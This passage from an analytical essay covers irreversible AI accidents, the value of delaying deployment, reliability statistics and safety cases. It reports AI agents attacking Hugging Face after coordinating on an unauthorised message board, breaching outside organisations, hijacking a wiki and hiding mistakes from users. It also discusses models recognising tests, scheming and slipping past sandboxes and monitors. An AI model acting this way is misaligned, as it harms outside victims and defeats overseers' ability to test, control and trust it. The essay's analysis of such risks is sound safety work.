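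The model assumes q stays the same. For AI it might rise, because later systems will be more capable. If q starts at 1 per cent and doubles after every accident, the chance of surviving five is 72 per cent. But the survivors' safety record would be misleading. Their accident rate would have fallen by 97 per cent while q had risen to 32 per cent, so irreversible accidents would be just as frequent as at the start.

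Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they design systems that learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, which lets an algorithm try everything. In the paper's approach, the agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and gradually needs less help. Under standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor even when some errors are irreparable. This suits a surgical robot working beside an experienced surgeon, but a frontier developer has no such mentor because nobody has built its next system before.

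### The value of waiting

If an error might be permanent, it can be worth giving something up to learn more before acting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the decision to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Someone who preserves the land keeps the option to build on it later, but building can't be undone. A calculation that uses only today's average estimate of costs and benefits leaves out the value of that option. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who extended this idea by treating any irreversible and uncertain commitment that can wait as equivalent to a financial option.

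Suppose a developer has a new AI system. Deploying it now yields a benefit of 5 during the first year. After that, the system turns out to be good, which is worth 50, or bad, which costs 150. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If deployment is irreversible, deploying now is worth

$$5 + 0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 150 = 15$$

This is positive, so deployment passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if a year of research would reveal whether the system is good, the developer can wait and deploy it only if it is. Waiting then gives up the 5 and is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. If the developer could reverse a bad deployment without loss, it would do best to deploy at once, for 5 + 40 = 45. If only deployment can reveal whether the system is good, the developer learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 40 − 30 = 10.

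| | Deploy now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and research reveals the truth | 15 | 40 |
| Reversible, and research reveals the truth | 45 | 40 |
| Irreversible, and only deployment reveals the truth | 15 | 10 |

Most real cases lie between these rows. If the research has a probability r of revealing the truth, waiting is worth 10 + 30r. This is more than the 15 from deploying now with no way to undo it whenever r exceeds one sixth, so even quite unreliable research can justify the delay. If the developer can undo a bad deployment with probability w, deploying now is worth 15 + 30w, which exceeds the 40 from waiting with perfect research only when w is above five sixths.

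Research sometimes settles such a question in advance. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that the physicists understood the laws involved well enough to calculate the risk, and that Arthur Compton had decided to leave the project if the probability was above three in a million. Nobody has a comparable theory of what happens inside a large AI model. The case for pausing AI development depends on whether research during the pause could produce such a theory, or at least tests good enough to pass the one-sixth threshold.

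### Whether an AI accident could be permanent

A severe accident is not necessarily irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that humanity fails to recover once it happens. The second probability corresponds to q. The paper requires anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would be unavailable.

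Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot learn by trial and error this time, because such an accident would kill those who might have learned from it, and that humanity therefore has only one real try. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the same assumption in an argument that *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs from an interview with him. He contrasts AI with cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes.

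The obvious reply is that developers can experiment on weaker systems first. Yudkowsky answers this at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people). His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A survivable experiment has to use an AI that could not kill everyone if it tried.
2. An AI that can reason correctly will know whether it is in that position.
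3. Its behaviour when it is too weak to succeed is therefore poor evidence of its behaviour when it is strong enough, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.
4. The first system powerful enough to kill everyone will therefore be a new case, however many weaker ones came before.

He compares this with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the probe, had flown others and knew the relevant physics very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced such a long, slow leak without gravity. A project can include many recoverable trials and still be impossible to recover if it fails as a whole. France, for example, could lose many skirmishes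 in 1940 and continue fighting, but it could not rebuild the Maginot Line after losing the war.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in 2022 that there would be a first critical try, but rejected the idea that nothing could be learned from experiments before it. Yudkowsky denies ever having held that idea. A commenter on his essay points out that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. The essay's examples aren't enough to determine this. Some show that knowledge sometimes fails to transfer even in a mature science, but in another, Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked there for six years.

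Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that organisations won't give a system control over important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, they expect its owner to shut it down and redesign it. They consider systems that deceive their testers an engineering problem, which advances in AI will also help to detect. They rely most on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity and protected infrastructure, to limit the damage when a system fails. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they advise institutions to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee rather than try to prevent all harm.

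This is close to Wildavsky's resilience, and it is persuasive for harms that stay within one company or sector. It is less convincing where a developer skips the gradual promotion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, for example by giving a new model wide access to the developer's own computers to speed up research. Narayanan and Kapoor's robot also fails openly, whereas a system that concealed its aims would pass the tests in step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument and gain more power with each promotion.

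Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Astronomers resolved a risk of this kind after early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and then settled the matter with further measurements. If research can settle whether a deployment would be disastrous, the first row of the table applies, and the developer should wait. Their definition therefore seems to support a pause more than they intend. They could reply that most of the relevant evidence comes from using AI, in which case the third row applies, or that they expect errors to be reversible, in which case the second row applies.

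According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves some questions open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Nobody has measured q for AI, and the two sides would put it at opposite ends of the scale. But q can be well below 100 per cent and still matter to a decision about trial and error. In the earlier model, an industry with a q of 10 per cent had a two in five chance of not surviving the period in which it learned from its accidents.

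### Whether small accidents give warning of large ones

Some people who expect dangerous AI hope that a smaller accident will come first and change everyone's mind. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms AI causes now are much smaller than those it might cause later. A smaller accident works as a warning only if it comes first, it has the same cause as the larger one, somebody understands it, and the people in charge act on it.

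The nuclear industry had such a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote to colleagues that the same error at higher power could uncover the core. The company had not sent its customers new instructions by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. (NASA also had warnings from earlier flights before it lost the shuttles Challenger and Columbia.) No rival was racing Babcock & Wilcox to finish a reactor, so ending a race would not be enough to make a developer heed its warnings.

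Warnings about AI may also be harder to interpret than a stuck valve. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but do not know that mercury poisoning is the cause. They think clear warnings are unlikely and that unclear ones have already arrived, such as models that cheat on coding tasks or pretend to share their developers' aims.

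A race can make even a clear warning useless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two developers that can each deploy AGI first. V is the value of success, π the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of the investment and D what a disaster costs each of them. If the winner takes everything, the leader and the follower can expect

$$\text{leader} = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{follower} = -(1-\pi)D$$

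The disaster hurts both developers equally, so D cancels when a developer with a rival compares leading with following, and it deploys whenever V exceeds I/π. A developer without a rival compares deploying with doing nothing, so it deploys only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

For illustration, suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200. A racing developer deploys once V passes 12.5, and a lone developer once it passes 62.5. If a serious accident then convinces everyone that a disaster would do twice as much damage as they had thought, D becomes 400. The lone developer's threshold rises to 112.5, while the racing developer's stays at 12.5. The racing threshold can even fall if each developer believes its own system is slightly safer than its rival's, because each then wants to deploy first to keep the rival's system from being deployed. If each puts its own π at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.78, the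 threshold is 7.5 before the accident and 2.5 after it.

The result depends on what developers learn from the accident. The model assumes that a warning changes beliefs about D, but people mainly learned from the Comet crashes that the aircraft was less safe than they had believed. If an AI accident lowers everyone's estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the racing threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. This restrains developers somewhat, but far less than it restrains a lone developer, whose threshold rises from 62.5 to 220. The model also assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy a system that is no safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can slow down and speed up again, a high enough risk of disaster ends the race, so a warning could end it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* itself acknowledges that an accident would slow developers if it led governments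 to make them post large sums as security before deployment, or to share the winner's gains.

### Staged release and rollback

AI developers also use trial and error, releasing a system gradually and correcting it as they go. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, watching for misuse before releasing each larger version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since defended "iterative deployment" as a way for society to get used to AI.

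In the earlier example, a first stage can provide the evidence that only deployment reveals. Suppose the developer serves a tenth of its customers for a year, which yields 0.5 instead of 5. If the system is bad, it does a tenth of the damage, 15, and the developer stops. The plan is worth

$$0.5 + 0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 15 = 37.5$$

Staged release is worth two and a half times as much as deploying to everyone at once, and nearly as much as learning the truth from research. But that holds only if the damage is proportional to the size of the release. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a tenth as many people probably does about a tenth of the harm. A system that escapes and copies itself may do all of the harm from the first stage, in which case staged release is worth only 10.5, less than releasing to everyone immediately. The value is also 10.5 if the system behaves well throughout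 the first stage and badly only after full release, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. Staged release also begins too late to help with accidents during training or internal testing.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, has worked for ordinary defects. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been published or stolen, because other people can keep copies. Rollback also cannot undo what a model has already done, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen.

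The means of correcting errors can also fail. In November 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to prolong its battery life. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that a distant probe is still out of reach even when engineers have a clever way to send it repairs. An AI system with access to its developer's computers could also disable the tools for correcting it, perhaps deliberately.

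Some actions also leave no time for a response. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an irreversible act as an instantaneous event that occurs at a rate Λ, which depends only on what the agent is able to do. The probability of at least one such act in a period T is then

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

however many monitors watch the agent. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, it is about 9.5 per cent over ten years. This follows directly from the assumption that monitoring doesn't affect Λ, and it would not hold for an agent that had to prepare its act over several days in view of its overseers. What does help in the model is prevention, for instance by imposing a delay before a large payment becomes final. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be to withhold the ability to take certain actions at all, which makes the system safer and also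 less useful.

### What a single developer could do differently

A developer loses less by waiting if it has no rivals. In the example, a single developer that waits gives up the 5 it would have earned in the first year. A rival, however, may deploy its own untested system during that year, with probability p. If it does, the developer gets nothing when that system is good and loses the same 150 when it is bad, an expected loss of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 40 − 70p, which is better than deploying immediately only if p is below about 36 per cent.

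*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence that rivalry affects safety choices. Participants in a race game chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. A single developer has no rival to fall behind. But the players risked only their winnings, and the experiment did not test how an organisation behaves without an opponent.

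A single developer can gain from this without a strict monopoly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a leader can wait if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy. The advantage ends when the rival gets close, because whichever side expects to lose may then rush to deploy an unsafe system. A Western monopoly with a Chinese rival a few months behind would face that risk.

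A monopoly's errors, however, affect everyone who uses frontier AI. When Britain grounded the Comet, airlines kept flying other aircraft, and Boeing and Douglas could use the findings in their own jets. If every hospital, bank and ministry depended on one developer's model, a government might be unable to withdraw it, and a recoverable defect could become permanent in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction" and that medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

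The effect of relying on a single developer depends on the type of accident. Suppose every developer's design has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and flaws in different designs are independent. With one developer, there is a 10 per cent chance that every user has a flawed system. With five, the chance that all the designs are flawed is only 1 in 100,000, so users would almost always have a sound system to switch to. But the chance that at least one of the five is flawed is 41 per cent. If a single flawed system is enough to cause an irreversible accident for everyone, the risk of such an accident is about four times as high with five developers as with one.

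Having several designs therefore helps with accidents that society can survive, but makes accidents it cannot survive more likely. Both effects are smaller in practice because competing developers use similar methods and hire from the same group of people, so the flaws in their designs are not independent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition and open models, but concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. A single developer could try to get some of the benefit of variety by having separate teams build two systems by different methods and keeping the second in reserve. It would have to pay for both, and the teams might still share a mistaken assumption, as de Havilland's designers and testers did.

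## Estimating risk without a history of failures

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how likely a severe accident is. If it has never had one, it can't calculate an accident rate the way airlines do. But statisticians can work out how much a period without accidents proves, if certain assumptions hold.

### What failure-free operation proves

Suppose that every deployment has the same probability p of a severe failure, and that deployments fail independently of one another. The chance that n deployments in a row go well is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean record would be. Statisticians commonly draw the line where the chance of such luck falls to 5 per cent:

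$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 deployments without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 deployments | 300 deployments |
| 1 in 10,000 deployments | 30,000 deployments |
| 1 in a million deployments | 3 million deployments |
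| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one system |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that fails on average once in 200 deployments still has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure, so a clean record of that length can't distinguish it from a system that never fails.

The last row comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a requirement that critical systems in airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

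### Testing software for very rare failures

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail once in ten billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Butler and Finelli say that such systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

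Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. But the remaining faults were rarer, so they took longer to find. Even if the improvement continued at the same rate, finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

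Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except by another long run without failures.

They also asked how much prior knowledge helps, starting with an observer who has none. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should estimate the chance of another t hours without one as

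$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion already observed. Prior knowledge reduces the observation needed only if it is already very strong. Somebody who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more has to believe before testing that the chance of a million failure-free hours is roughly even.

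Testing is easier for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for their target if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Computers have also become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could now simulate far more operation, but still thought their basic message was valid. With enough simulated tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a wrong one.

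### Why AI breaks the assumptions

A million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate 340,000 years of operation in about four months. This would be weaker evidence than 340,000 years of independent operation, because the copies have the same weights and so tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose that 3 million sessions without a failure consist of 300 kinds of task, with 10,000 sessions of each, and that sessions of the same kind either all succeed or all fail. The developer has then seen only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent instead of one in a million. Real sessions of the same kind are less alike than this, so the right bound is probably between the two.

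The clean record also covers only one model in one kind of use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to test it in one environment and predict its failures in another. A model that has answered questions safely for a year may behave differently once it can spend money or control other computers. When the developer replaces it, the new model has no record of its own. How much can be inferred from the old record depends on how similar the two models are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software.

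They give a formula for the case where the only evidence is that a development method has worked before. If it has produced n safe systems out of n, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next will be safe is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a single developer that has built four safe models would have a one in six chance of failing with the fifth. If five developers had each built four safe models by the same method, the risk for the next model would be one in 22. The rule treats each model as an independent trial, so it understates the five developers' risk if they copy one another. Still, a single developer would probably produce fewer distinct systems to learn from, particularly if it used its monopoly to go slowly. The rule also assumes that the earlier models were safe, which a lack of accidents doesn't establish.

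An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which a flight computer can't do. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then 3,000 clean tests provide no more evidence than 300 that it didn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, they provide no evidence. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

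Training can make risk harder to estimate. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Developers often test models in situations that give them a reason to deceive. If developers then train a model to pass these tests, it may learn to behave honestly or only to recognise the tests. In the second case, the test results improve because training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

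### How older industries coped with few accidents

Nuclear engineers could not wait for meltdowns to learn how often they happen, so they calculated the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If cooling fails only when both the main pump and its backup fail, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either of two failures would be enough, the engineer adds them, which is approximately right when both are small. Suppose the main pump fails once in 100 years and the backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. The reactor would then lose cooling once in 100,000 years, which is too rare to observe directly but can be calculated from two rates that engineers can measure.

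The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood disables both pumps once in 10,000 years, the reactor loses cooling 11 times as often as the first calculation implied. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the outside power supply and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, applied fault trees to two American reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

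Core melts have since been more frequent than the study estimated, though how much more depends on what is counted. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about one in five, so the American record alone doesn't refute the study. Worldwide, there have been five core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years, when the study's rate implies about one. If the melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be less than half a per cent. But one tsunami caused three of them, which leaves three separate accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. Chernobyl's reactor was also very different from the two in the study.

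The study was more useful as a guide to what might go wrong. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators then worried about most, and Three Mile Island was an accident of the kind it described. A single AI developer could draw a fault tree for its safeguards, such as the sandbox (a closed computing environment) and the monitor that watches for bad behaviour. If the sandbox lets through one escape attempt in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100, there would be one unnoticed escape in 100,000 attempts if the two fail independently. But a model that can get out of the sandbox may also be capable enough to avoid the monitor. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar difficulty with separately written programs, which tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

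Engineers have also used near misses to estimate risk. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed 19,400 reports from American nuclear plants and identified 169 events that could have led to severe core damage. They estimated the probability that each event would have done so, added up the probabilities, and divided the total by the number of reactor-years. In a hypothetical case, ten events with a 1 per cent chance each add up to 0.1 expected accidents, which over 500 reactor-years is a rate of one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. For 1969 to 1979, they estimated roughly two to five accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The industry disputed this estimate, which was far higher than the Reactor Safety Study's.

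Aviation regulators had to persuade people to report near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976, the FAA and NASA started a confidential reporting system. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names and can't punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

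The system collects warnings but can't measure how often problems occur, because people choose whether to report. Ten reports of a problem may reflect ten events or 1,000. A single AI developer could adopt the same arrangement for its staff, with an outside body receiving the reports. Its warnings would reach every team building frontier AI, unlike United's. Confidentiality would be harder to protect, since a report about an experiment that only six people worked on would come close to identifying its source even without a name.

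In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organisations with little experience study each event in more detail, ask people with different interests to interpret it, and use near misses and imagined accidents as additional cases. They also warned that an organisation can come to agree on an interpretation without becoming any more accurate. When two aircraft nearly collide, for example, one person sees proof that a collision is possible and another sees proof that pilots avoid collisions. Similarly, an AI developer whose monitor catches a model trying to escape could conclude either that its models try to escape or that its monitor works.

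### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers have now had near misses of their own, and some incidents that harmed outsiders. In several cases during 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using computers) reached systems outside the developer's control.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board.

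Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents going back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Two other cases involved OpenAI. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI had known about the hijacking and chosen not to disclose it. It later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In the second case, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders had made it public.

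| Date | Developer | Consequence | Who investigated or revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI | Agents hijacked a dormant German wiki | Reuters revealed it in September |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in July |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI and METR investigated |
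| Public by mid-September 2026 | OpenAI | Agents intruded into RubyGems | Outsiders reported it before OpenAI did |

These cases show that such incidents happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because developers have not published how many agents they run, for how long or with what access. Ten incidents would be a rate of one in 1,000 if there had been 10,000 runs, but one in a million if there had been 10 million. It is also unclear what counts as a trial. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one trial per agent, in which case 58 per cent of them failed, or as a single failure among an unknown number of similar tests. Agents that exchange messages and join the same attack are not independent trials.

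The number of incidents is also uncertain. In three of the four rows, the public learned of the incident from someone other than the developer. This suggests other incidents have gone unreported, especially where there was no victim to notice. On 16 September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected model behaviour and published six, including cases where models hid mistakes from users. The Business Times notes OpenAI's warning that the six were not a full account and should not be taken as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

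Two independent sources of reports would make it possible to estimate how many incidents went unreported. Suppose the developer's monitors find 20 incidents and outsiders find ten, five of which the monitors also found. The monitors caught half of what the outsiders found, so if they catch half of all incidents, there were about 40 in total, and both groups missed about 15. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate would be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to see. The method also requires outsiders who can look for incidents themselves.

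New laws will add to the record. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit. But California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so it would leave out many near misses. Estimating a rate from the incidents reported would also require a measure of exposure. California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries, but these would be hard to keep anonymous if there were only one developer.

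MIRI's essay contrasts AI developers with refineries, where engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models. AI developers have benchmarks (standard tests of ability), but the essay's author knew of no developer that had published its estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. For the probability of extinction, the essay relies on a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. The survey records expert opinion, which can't replace data on accidents. The lack of such data is also partly why insurers find the worst losses so hard to price.

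### Safety cases as a substitute

A developer without a known failure rate can still explain why it expects a system to be safe. British nuclear regulation has used such explanations, called safety cases, since 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, where developers would have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

Aviation provides some support for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements, even though testing could never have established the failure rates regulators ask for. They attribute the crashes that did happen to wrong or missing requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Slow and expensive engineering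 therefore seems to achieve a level of safety that nobody can measure in advance.

But that engineering relies on developers understanding how their software works, and developers of large AI models mostly don't. They depend instead on testing from outside, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods provide "very low confidence". They add that methods suitable for everyday products don't become adequate for critical ones just because people try harder.

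A safety case should contain two judgements, in their view: how safe the system is, and how confident the assessors are in that answer. An invented example shows why the second matters. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, and reviewers are 95 per cent confident that its argument is correct. If it is wrong, they think the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is

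$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a billion would barely change the total risk, while raising the reviewers' confidence to 99 per cent would cut it to about one in 10,000.

The best way to gain that confidence is to rule out an accident by design. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which they find much more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. For AI, the closest equivalent is to argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument was easier to make for older models, and it fails once a model is capable enough, which is when the developer most needs a safety argument.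 A developer can also put a simpler, well-understood program between the model and the outside world to block dangerous actions, if someone can define those actions beforehand.

People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend recording every doubt about an argument, then refuting it or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Without rivals, a single developer would depend on its own staff and outside evaluators to raise such doubts.

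Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of choices engineers made throughout development, with testing as only one step. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway.

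They also note that AI has no equivalent of the industry standards that set the level of safety a car maker must demonstrate. In one of their examples of risk reduction, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Without a standard, nobody can say whether that is low enough. The rate is still very high for a system that runs millions of times, and part of the improvement might come from models learning to recognise the tests.

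Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks safety cases distort people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk that engineers gather throughout development. Both sides reject a document written at the end to defend a decision, so they disagree less than it seems.

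OpenAI has since moved towards the earlier start that Feakins and colleagues want. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also recommend alerts that automatically pause a run and tamper-proof records of what agents do. Such records would help with the missing logs that hampered the Hugging Face investigation.

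The September guidelines left out deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The reviews may go to an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. It also reported that it had introduced safety cases and had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay is evidence that a developer with rivals will sometimes hold back a release. To establish that the safety cases are accurate, somebody would still have to compare their claims with what the models later did.

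A safety case can be useful even if it never produces a trustworthy number, because a developer that can't complete one has a reason not to proceed. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view of software. If nobody could verify that it met its requirements, its owners could decide not to use it, use it with limited confidence that it met them, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They considered this last choice a political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and thought engineers should not disguise it by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

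## Judging one developer with nobody to compare it to

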